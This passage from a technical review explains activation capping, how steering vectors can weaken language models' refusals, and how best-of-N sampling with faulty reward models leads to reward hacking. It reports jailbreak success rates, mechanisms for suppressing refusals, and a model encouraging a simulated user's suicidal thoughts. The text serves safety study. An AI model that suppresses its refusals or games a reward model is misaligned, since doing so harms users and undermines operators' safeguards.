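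These comparisons mostly measure whether a model will mention or do something when the operator wants it to. They don't involve users who are working against the operator. A method that acts inside the model might have more of an advantage with such users.

### Activation capping

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used conditional steering to address the safety problem of chatbots slipping out of their usual character. They had models answer questions while playing 275 roles, such as a ghost, a bard and a consultant, and while behaving normally. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position on it is the projection h·v, where v is the axis scaled to length one.

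In simulated conversations about coding, models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis. They drifted away from it when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their consciousness. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Models that had moved away from the Assistant end were also more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, although the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The axis measures how far a model is out of character, which is only partly related to harm. For example, the angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

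Activation capping sets a floor, τ, under the projection:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the projection is already above the floor, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to the floor. For example, with v = (1, 0) and a floor of τ = 2, the activation (4, 3) stays the same and (1, 3) becomes (2, 3), whereas ordinary steering would have shifted both.

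Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 samples of models behaving normally or playing roles, and tried several percentiles of those projections as the floor. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability, and was close to the average projection of the Assistant's ordinary answers. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B (layers 46 to 53) and sixteen of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

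They tested the method on 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that told the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When they sent the capped Llama the same user messages from the conversation about suicide, it recognised the distress and suggested that the user also seek out other people.

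This is a good result for so small a change, but the 60% is a relative reduction. Without capping, 65% to 89% of these jailbreaks succeeded on the three models in the study, so a 60% cut would still leave about 26% to 35% succeeding. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the floor based on results from the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones. All of these jailbreaks worked by changing the model's character, so the result may not extend to attacks that don't.

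Capping guarantees that the projection at the capped layers stays at or above the floor, whatever the user types. But this only constrains a number inside the model, and the model still gave many harmful answers with the cap in place.

### A floor measured in English

Lu and colleagues calculated the axis and the floor from English text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, with translated roles and questions. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Random variation can't explain most of this, because two separate extractions in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili 0.886. Languages with more text on the web tended to be closer to English. Chinese was an exception at only 0.621, even though a Chinese company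 developed the model.

The floor transferred to other languages even less well. Yoo and colleagues took the model's normal behaviour in each language, with no role and no jailbreak, and measured its projection on the English axis at the layers that Lu and colleagues had capped. The projection was above the English floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and generally furthest below in those with the least text on the web. Capping in English mostly leaves ordinary answers alone and acts when the model drifts, but the same setting in Swahili or Tamil would push on ordinary answers too, so it would no longer be usefully conditional.

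Yoo and colleagues measured only the projections and did not run capping in the other languages, so its effect there is unknown. Capping could even help if models are less safe in those languages because they sit further from the Assistant end. But tests by Yang and colleagues, which applied steering built from English examples to requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, give some reason to worry. Vectors built by subtracting averages raised the concept score by 0.31 points in both English and the other languages, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the others, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. The plain prompt kept its full overall benefit in the other languages.

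An operator could calculate a separate floor for each language, and might still be able to use the English axis as the direction. Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen in nine languages while using a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. Steering towards the Assistant end cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%. Each language's own axis did better than the English one at every strength of steering towards that end, but the difference was statistically significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points.

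## Why can steering one trait weaken a model's refusals?

A steering vector built for politeness or tidy formatting can also change whether the model refuses harmful requests, just as one built for caution can make the model more formal. This happens when the vector has a component along a direction that affects refusals.

Suppose a model refuses whenever a score, w·h, is above a threshold, where w is a fixed list of numbers. After steering, the score is

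w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

so it moves by α(w·v), whatever the operator built v to do.

Suppose w = (1, 0) and the threshold is 1. A harmful request with activations h = (2, 1) has a score of w · h = 2, so the model refuses it. The second number tracks politeness, and the operator adds v = (−0.5, 1) at strength α = 3 to increase it. The activations become (0.5, 4). The model is more polite, but the score has dropped to 0.5, below the threshold, so the model answers the harmful request.

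At strength 1 the score would have been 1.5, so the model would still have refused, but by a smaller margin. Suppose a known attack prompt lowers the score by 0.8. It fails on the unsteered model, where it leaves a score of 1.2, but succeeds on the model steered at strength 1, where it leaves 0.7. An operator who tested only plain requests at that strength would have missed this weakness.

If w·v is positive, steering instead makes the model refuse more requests, including some harmless ones that were already near the threshold.

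### Vectors built from harmless data

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a company might well want to use. They built the first, meant to reduce needless refusals, from 100 everyday instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. They built the second, meant to make the model answer in JSON (a text format that other programs can read), from 400 requests with and without an instruction to use that format.

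As intended, the compliance vector cut Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of Llama 2 7B's outputs that were valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

Xiong and colleagues then gave the models 400 harmful requests, worded plainly. With the compliance vector, the share that Llama 3 8B answered harmfully rose from 2% to 38.5%. With the JSON vector, the share for Llama 2 7B rose from 0% to 11.5%. The first result is not very surprising, since the compliance vector was meant to suppress refusals, but the harm far outweighed the benefit. Refusals of harmless requests on the same model fell only from 2% to 0%. The JSON result is more worrying, because an operator would have no obvious reason to run safety tests after changing the output format.

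Known attack prompts worked better on the steered models too. On Llama 2 7B, one set succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and about 89% with the JSON vector. Two other sets, each tried on only 50 requests, showed smaller increases. With the JSON vector, each of those sets had two or three extra successes, which could be chance. In all these tests, the attacker could neither see nor change the vector.

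### The first few tokens

Xiong and colleagues explain their results with a hypothesis that Qi and colleagues put forward in 2024, known as shallow safety alignment. According to this hypothesis, safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first k tokens) × P(the rest, given the first k tokens)

Safety training makes a model very likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal, such as an apology. An answer that begins with an apology normally continues as a refusal. But if the answer begins helpfully, the model tends to continue helpfully, and training has done much less to prevent that.

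A modest change to the logits at the start can therefore have a large effect. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and with a helpful phrase the other 2%. If steering lowers the refusal's logit by 3 relative to the alternative, the odds of a refusal fall from 49:1 to about 2.4:1, and the model opens helpfully about 29% of the time. This would also explain the JSON result, since a JSON answer usually starts with a bracket and a refusal usually doesn't.

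To check this explanation, Xiong and colleagues took 125 harmful answers written by another model and compared the next-token probabilities at each point with and without steering. As the hypothesis predicts, the difference was largest in the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. Once an answer has a harmful opening, the unsteered model gives the tokens that follow much the same probabilities as the steered one.

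Their second piece of evidence is weaker because it doesn't show how many refusals the model will lose. They plotted the activations of harmful and harmless requests to Llama 3 8B on a two-dimensional map, and found that steering moved about 61% of the harmful requests to the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58% with the JSON vector. But on a second set of harmful requests, the model's refusal rate fell from 86% to 30% with the compliance vector and only to 83% with the JSON vector, according to one of the two judges they used.

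### The refusal direction

The toy example assumed that one direction, w, controls refusal. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported something close to this in real models. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding this direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones.

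*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) used this direction to predict which steering vectors would weaken refusals. The researchers built vectors for nine traits, including flattery, self-awareness and openness, and applied them at several strengths to six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests, both worded plainly and with two known attack prompts.

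On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the attack prompts, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50. These changes would have been hard to detect with ordinary tests of ability. On the largest model, the three vectors that Li and colleagues checked changed scores on a general knowledge benchmark by at most 1.5 points.

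The cosine similarity between a trait's vector and the refusal direction predicted how steering would affect refusals. Attack success rose when the vector pointed against the refusal direction and fell when it pointed along it. The trait's name was a poor guide. Steering towards flattery made models answer more harmful requests, as one might guess, but steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them answer fewer, and also made them refuse many more harmless ones.

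With one of the attack prompts, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B. The exception probably means little, because with that prompt steering changed the model's attack success by only 1.4 points on average, so there was hardly any variation to explain. In the same model, the similarity explained 66% of the variation on plain requests and 88% with the other attack prompt. Each figure comes from just nine vectors, so none is very precise.

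Li and colleagues then tried to remove the cause. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, the part of v that overlaps with it is (v·r)r, and the operator can subtract that part before steering:

v⊥ = v − (v·r)r

In the toy example, with r = w, the subtraction turns (−0.5, 1) into (0, 1), so the score stays at 2 at any strength and the model keeps refusing. In the real models, the subtraction reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest.

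So the overlap predicts most of the damage, but removing it prevents only about a fifth. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, of which r is only one, and that later layers may recreate the part that the operator removed. Either explanation would fit the results. A vector that overlaps with r probably also overlaps with related directions, so this overlap can be a good warning sign even if r accounts for only some of the damage.

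*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that a single direction is enough to control the refusals that come from safety training, and that adding more directions helps little. This doesn't contradict the point above, because other directions may also be able to switch refusals off. The same study found that even five directions could not reliably control refusals in general contexts, and that removing the safety-related directions did little to suppress those refusals. The pharmacy's rule against recommending doses comes from its instructions, not from the model's safety training, so a vector's similarity to r may not indicate whether the assistant will keep to the rule.

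### Vectors taken from a badly trained model

Steering can also accidentally change behaviours other than refusal. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured nine aspects of safety, including bias and false statements, and found that steering one routinely affected others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered each of 67 behaviours, from coding assistance to safety-sensitive requests, and measured the effect on all the others. On each of its three models, only 47 to 52 of the 67 steering vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change.

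Side effects can be much broader if the vector comes from bad training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them a little further) on programming answers with security flaws, and the models began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector could produce the same effect without changing the model's own weights.

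They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They gave the original model and the fine-tuned one the same 6,000 programming requests, without the answers, and averaged the differences between their activations to get a vector pointing from the original model towards the fine-tuned one. They added this vector to the original model at strength 3, in four of its 64 layers, while the model read each request and wrote the first three tokens of its answer. They repeated the procedure on five other models.

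The table gives the percentage of 313 harmful requests that each model answered in a way that was both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
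| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

On a second test of 300 requests, all six models also gave more harmful answers with the vector than after fine-tuning. The steered answers contained less stray programming material, which would make them more useful to someone trying to do harm.

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is more dangerous than fine-tuning. This is doubtful for Qwen3.5 27B, because a second run in the same study, with the same listed layers and strength, gave 33.6% instead of 23.3%. That difference is much larger than the 3.5-point gap between steering and fine-tuning. The comparison is also uneven, because at strength 3 the software adds three times the average difference that fine-tuning made. For Llama and the older Qwen model, though, the gap is too wide to be explained by variation between runs.

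The effect depended heavily on steering strength. When the researchers steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5 27B instead, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37.4% at strength 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at strength 3 and zero at strength 5. Only four of the 313 answers at strength 5 made sense, so the zero doesn't show that the model had become safe again.

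As a control, Cao and colleagues built a vector in the same way from a model fine-tuned on secure code. Steering with it produced no harmful answers on either test, and nearly all the answers were coherent, so the damage came from what was in the vector rather than from steering itself. Oddly, the model fine-tuned on secure code answered 9.9% of harmful requests on one test and 15% on the other, so steering was safer than fine-tuning in this case.

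The term "emergent misalignment" doesn't quite fit these results. Both tests consist of direct requests for harmful help, so they measure lost refusals, whereas the models in the original research misbehaved in open-ended conversation and could still refuse direct requests. The study does show that a vector derived from one narrow kind of bad data can weaken refusals in all 16 categories of request on the two tests. An honest operator wouldn't build such a vector on purpose, but could use one unknowingly. Cao and colleagues point out that operators could store vectors in a database and reuse them, and someone who takes a vector from a database can't tell from its numbers what data went into it.

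### Small models, mostly old ones

Xiong and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion weights, and Li and colleagues tested models of similar age. Cao and colleagues tested much newer Qwen3.5 models, and steering weakened those models' refusals too. None of the three studies tested a model close to the strongest ones now in use, so their percentages are a poor estimate of how steering would affect refusals in the strongest models.

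However, the results give little reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger models. Li and colleagues fitted a line to predict a vector's effect on attack success from its similarity to the refusal direction. With known attack prompts, the line was steeper for the larger Qwen models. For one of these prompts, a vector with a similarity of −0.1 would add about 19 points of attack success per unit of strength on the 32-billion-weight model, compared with about 13 on the 7-billion-weight model. With plain requests, the slope showed no clear trend with size.

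### Repairing the vector

The simplest fix is to change the data used to build the vector. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt their compliance vector from 50 harmless requests paired with helpful answers and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals, so that willingness to answer no longer separated the wanted responses from the rest. On Llama 3 8B, harmful answers to plain requests fell from 36% with the old vector to 5% with the new one, against 4% with no steering. (These figures come from a separate run, so they differ a little from the earlier ones.) The success rate of known attack prompts fell from 93% to 76%, close to the unsteered 73%. The model refused 1% of harmless requests, below the original 2%. This is a large improvement for so little work, but Xiong and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it comes from one model.

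An operator who already has a steering vector can try to remove the part that weakens refusals. Subtracting the known refusal direction does too little, so Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for a better direction to subtract. Their software adjusts the direction step by step to restore the probability of refusal words such as "cannot" in the first four tokens of answers to harmful requests. The vector must keep its intended effect, and the model must not refuse more harmless requests than before.

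They tested the method on vectors for three traits: self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three traits and over all prompt types (plain requests and six kinds of known attack prompt).

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
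| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

On average, the repaired vectors kept between 88% and 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model. The repair also worked against three kinds of attack prompt not used in the search. But for the worst combination of trait and attack prompt on Llama, attack success was 8.3% after the repair, compared with 4.7% without steering.

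Both limits were necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped them for the corrigibility vector on Llama, attack success fell slightly further, but false refusals rose by 50 points and the model refused almost everything. There is also no proof that the search will find the best direction or meet the limits exactly, so an operator would have to test each repaired vector.

*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the whole vector instead of subtracting one direction from it. The adjustment makes activations at a later layer match those produced by the original vector on 32 harmless prompts, and those of the unsteered model on 32 harmful prompts. Steering Qwen 2.5 7B towards corrigibility, a trait that safety researchers want, had raised attack success from 28.7% to 45.0%. The adjusted vector brought the rate below the unsteered level and kept the intended effect.

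The same method can adjust a vector that causes too many refusals, but it works less well. A refusal vector on the same model cut harmful answers from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full answers to harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. After adjustment, full answers to harmless requests rose to 61.3%, but harmful answers rose to 27.5%, which reversed nearly three quarters of the safety gain.

Aravindan and colleagues also describe a case that their method may handle badly. If an operator steers a model towards French, its refusals should be in French too, but the method matches the steered model to the unsteered one on harmful prompts, which could make it refuse in English. The operator must also run the procedure again for every new vector.

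A method called COAST sounds like another repair of this kind, but it protects something else. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the new activation x that has a chosen similarity to the steering direction and the same length as h, while changing other features f as little as possible. They define the damage as the average of

(f·(x − h))²

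and in practice estimate it from activations on ordinary text, which gives more weight to directions that the model uses heavily. This preserved general abilities well, with up to 20% higher accuracy than plain vector addition for the same steering success. But the experiments steered models away from refusing, and counted harmful answers as successes. They are evidence that an operator can limit the damage to a model's mathematics or general knowledge, and none at all that the method protects refusals.

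The last repair changes the model as well as the vector. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of the layer where steering takes place with a new component, trained to respond to steering on the intended trait while answering harmful requests as the original model does. On three sets of harmful requests held out of training, one type of steering vector gave an attack success rate of 42.5% on the original Gemma 3 4B and 14.4% on the version with the new component. On Gemma 3 12B, the rate fell from 35.0% to 12.9%. The rest of the model stays frozen, but the new component has trained weights of its own, so this is partly retraining.

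## What happens when a reward model picks the best of many answers?

Best-of-N returns only answers that the unaltered model generated. It doesn't change the activations, so it can't weaken a model's refusals the way a steering vector can. It can still make harmful answers more common, because it changes how often each answer reaches the user.

For each request, the software draws N answers independently from the reference model π_ref and returns the one with the highest reward model score, r(y).

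Suppose the pharmacy's model has only three possible answers to the ibuprofen question: a vague one (60%), a decent one (30%) and an excellent one (10%), and the reward model ranks them in that order. Best-of-4 returns the vague answer only if all four draws are vague, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or 13%. The chance that no draw is excellent is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so the decent answer wins 53% of the time and the excellent one 34%. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula when no two answers have the same score:

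P(best-of-N returns y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Here F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower. Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so it would return the same answers if every score were multiplied by ten.

### The ideal that best-of-N approximates

An operator wants high scores but also wants to stay close to the reference model, which keeps its general abilities and is where the reward model's scores are most reliable. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

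KL(π‖π_ref) = sum over all y of π(y) × log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π favours answers that π_ref rarely gives. The operator then looks for the policy π that maximises

(average of r(y) under π) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

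where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the quantity to be maximised cancels π_ref and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

Only the second part depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the best choice is π = π*.

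This is called the tilted distribution. If the three answers above score 0, 1 and 2 and β is 1, their probabilities are 28%, 38% and 34%. Compared with best-of-4, the excellent answer is equally likely and the vague one is twice as likely, because tilting depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

Nobody can sample from the tilted distribution directly, because Z is a sum over every answer the model could write. One workaround is to draw answers from the reference model and accept or reject each at random, with probabilities chosen so that the accepted answers follow the tilted distribution. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this can take about exp(R/β) draws, where R is the highest possible score. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 draws for one answer.

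*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes two approximations that need less computation. Soft best-of-N draws N answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λr), instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Best-of-Poisson runs ordinary best-of-N but chooses N at random each time. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson and the tilted distribution with the same average score have KL divergences from the reference model that differ by at most 0.007.

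### At most N times as likely

Best-of-N can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the N draws is harmful. Let A be any set of answers, and let p be the chance that a single draw falls in A. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(best-of-N returns an answer in A) ≤ p + p + … + p = Np

This is a relative guarantee, which limits the risk to at most N times p. The proof doesn't depend on the reward model, so the bound holds however bad the scores are, even if an attacker chose them. However, p must be the risk of the model that produces the draws, under the same prompt and settings.

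Many papers instead describe best-of-N by its KL divergence from the reference model, which they give as log N − (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound and can be far too high. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when the N draws almost never include the same answer twice, which is typical of long answers.

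For rare harms, the KL bound is much weaker than the factor of N. At N = 100, the KL bound is about 3.6, which would allow a policy to raise the probability of an answer from 0.1% under the reference model to about 62%. The factor of N limits best-of-100 to 10% at most.

The benefit of increasing N also shrinks as N grows. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate of best-of-N against a single draw, as judged by the reward model, is at most N/(N+1). Going from N = 10 to N = 100 raises this limit from 91% to 99% but multiplies the bound on harm by ten.

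### Quantilizers

The same kind of bound appeared earlier in research on hypothetical agents much more powerful than any that existed. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there. Taylor worried about agents that always take the action with the highest score, because the score may leave out something important. For example, an agent scored only on the money it makes on the stock market would not be penalised for causing a crash.

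Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm that the score doesn't measure is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The factor is 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on expected harm gets a higher expected score. If no action may become more than ten times as likely, an agent gets the highest expected score by making the highest-scoring actions ten times as likely.

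Best-of-10 has the same limit as a quantilizer that uses the top 10%, but it returns an answer from the top 10% only 65% of the time. One commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that drawing N actions from a trusted language model and taking the best is simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good.

These results depend heavily on the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* argues for trusting it on the grounds that designers may forget to penalise some possible failures, but should remember to penalise the mistakes they often make themselves. A language model's common mistakes, however, may not be ones its operator has thought of. The original theorems also assume that whatever the score leaves out can only be harmful, so they don't cover the loss of benefits that the score failed to count.

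The guarantee also weakens when a chatbot uses best-of-N for every reply in a conversation. If some harm requires three particular replies in a row, best-of-10 can make each reply ten times as likely, and so the sequence a thousand times as likely. An operator therefore can't simply multiply the harm rate of whole conversations by N. In this example, the factor stays at ten only when each reply does its harm independently of the others.

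### A perfect checker and a faulty one

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to some request 20% of the time, and a perfect checker scores every right answer above every wrong one. If the checker picks the best of N = 10 answers, the user gets a wrong one only if all ten are wrong. The chance of that is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million.

This assumes that the model fails 20% of the time on that particular request. If instead it always fails on one request in five and never on the others, its average failure rate is also 20%, but best-of-10 doesn't reduce it. An operator therefore can't use the average failure rate on a test to predict how much best-of-N will help.

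Now suppose that a harmful answer has a probability of 0.001 and that the reward model mistakenly ranks it above everything else. The user gets it whenever it appears among the draws. With N = 100, the chance is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

which is just below the bound of 10%. With N = 1,000 it would be 63%. Most users of the unaltered model would never have seen this answer, and an ordinary safety test of a few hundred draws could easily have missed it.

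*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared accurate and faulty checkers on simulated robots. The reference model turns camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements. The software sampled up to 75 sequences at a time, predicted each one's outcome with a physics simulator, and chose the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The 60 tasks had safety rules, such as not touching a person's hand.

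With an accurate simulator, the share of runs that broke a rule fell from 10.3% with one candidate to 4.5% with 75. Some violations remained, partly because good progress could outweigh a predicted violation. When the researchers put errors into the simulator, such as 10 centimetres of noise in the positions of objects, the share fell only to 9.1%.

Extra sampling still helped slightly on average, even with a faulty simulator, but it also led to more unsafe choices that the simulator had marked as safe. In one test, the software rejected every sequence with a predicted violation and took the best of the rest. With noisy positions, it made 95 unsafe choices at N = 5 and 161 at N = 75, from the same starting situations. A stricter filter based on the same predictions could not have prevented these, because the simulator had predicted no violation.

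Some individual settings got worse with more sampling. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, violations on one group of tasks near people rose from 10% at N = 30 to 18% at N = 75. There were only 50 runs at each value of N, so the increase from five violations to nine could be chance.

### Why more sampling eventually hurts

The errors matter more as N grows because best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, and a very high score can come from either an excellent answer or a large overestimate by the reward model. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

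Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this happens for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and spread σ_c, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean μ_w and spread σ_w. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, the right answers win at first and the wrong ones catch up at about

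n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

For example, if the scores of right answers have mean 1 and spread 1, and those of wrong answers have mean 0 and spread 1.5, then n* = e², or about 7. If the spread for wrong answers is 1.3 instead, n* is about 260. So a small change in how the reward model scores wrong answers can greatly change the safe number of samples. The formula is approximate, and it gives the number of samples at which the top right and wrong answers score about the same, which isn't exactly where accuracy peaks.

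Even where an imperfect reward model eventually picks a right answer as more are sampled, the failure rate falls slowly. Yano and colleagues show that when the scores follow a bell curve, the failure rate falls roughly as a power of n, the number of answers, whereas with a perfect checker it falls exponentially.

In experiments, quality commonly has a single peak as N grows. If it always did, operators could raise N until quality began to fall and then stop. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point, but as stated, it can't be right for every reward model. Suppose that, from the lowest scores to the highest, the first 50% of answers are bad, the next 40% good, the next 9.9% bad and the top 0.1% good. The chance of a good answer rises from 40% for a single draw to 61% for best-of-3, falls to 7% for best-of-30 and rises again to 63% for best-of-1,000.

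### Coverage and the price of error

Huang and colleagues ask how far best-of-N can fall short of some good policy π*, given a reward model r̂ that only approximates the true reward r*. They measure the reward model's error by its average squared mistake on the reference model's own answers:

ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² for y drawn from π_ref

The other ingredient is coverage, which measures how well the reference model already produces the answers that the good policy would give:

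C = average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) for y drawn from π*

If the reference model is correct 5% of the time, and π* gives only those correct answers, in the same relative proportions, then each correct answer is 20 times as likely under π*, so C = 20. A low C means good coverage. If the reference model almost never writes an answer, no way of choosing among its samples can make up for that.

For large enough N, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall in average true reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

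R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows with N because, as proved above, best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely, so it can raise the average squared mistake from ε² to at most Nε². The average size of a mistake is at most the square root of the average squared mistake, so it is at most √(Nε²).

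With ε = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, the second term is 0.1 at N = 4 and 0.5 at N = 100. At N = 400 it reaches 1, and the bound no longer rules anything out. A reward model has an ε of 0.05 if it scores 99% of answers exactly right and overrates the other 1% by 0.5. If it ranks the overrated answers above all the others, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time.

A better proof could not remove the growing term, because Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall does grow this way. They also show that even with the ideal N, best-of-N can fall short by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method has a shortfall proportional to ε. For ε = 0.05, those are 0.14 and 0.05, ignoring constants and coverage. Finding the ideal N is a separate problem, since it depends on C and ε and can differ between requests.

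### A pessimistic way to choose

In best-of-N, one number controls both how widely the software searches and how much it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism, which aims for the distribution

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

The operator chooses β, and the software calculates the cutoff λ that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers that score below λ get zero probability. Above λ, probability rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

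The software first draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate the cutoff λ. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.1. Then λ is 0.5, because the weights max(0, (r̂ − 0.5)/0.1) are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which average 1. The software goes through the answers in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If the highest possible score is 1, these probabilities are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The software returns the first answer it accepts or, if it accepts none, one more draw from the reference model.

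This rule can make an answer at most about R/β times as likely, however many samples the software draws. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is roughly 10 times, compared with 22,000 times under the tilted distribution. Huang and colleagues prove that the algorithm matches the best possible guarantee, up to a constant, if the operator picks the right β. For any fixed β, drawing more samples also can't push quality below a certain level.

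The test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 answers per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to drawing a single answer, for two small models and four reward models in order of size.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini: best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini: pessimistic | Mistral 7B: best-of-N | Mistral 7B: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
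| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than using a single sampled answer, and the pessimistic algorithm prevented this loss. With the strongest reward model, even 8,192 samples did no visible harm, and on Mistral the pessimistic algorithm improved results less than best-of-N did. The comparison also favours the pessimistic algorithm, which ran with its best β while best-of-N ran with a very large, untuned N. The results are good evidence that the pessimistic algorithm protects against oversampling, but weak evidence that it beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

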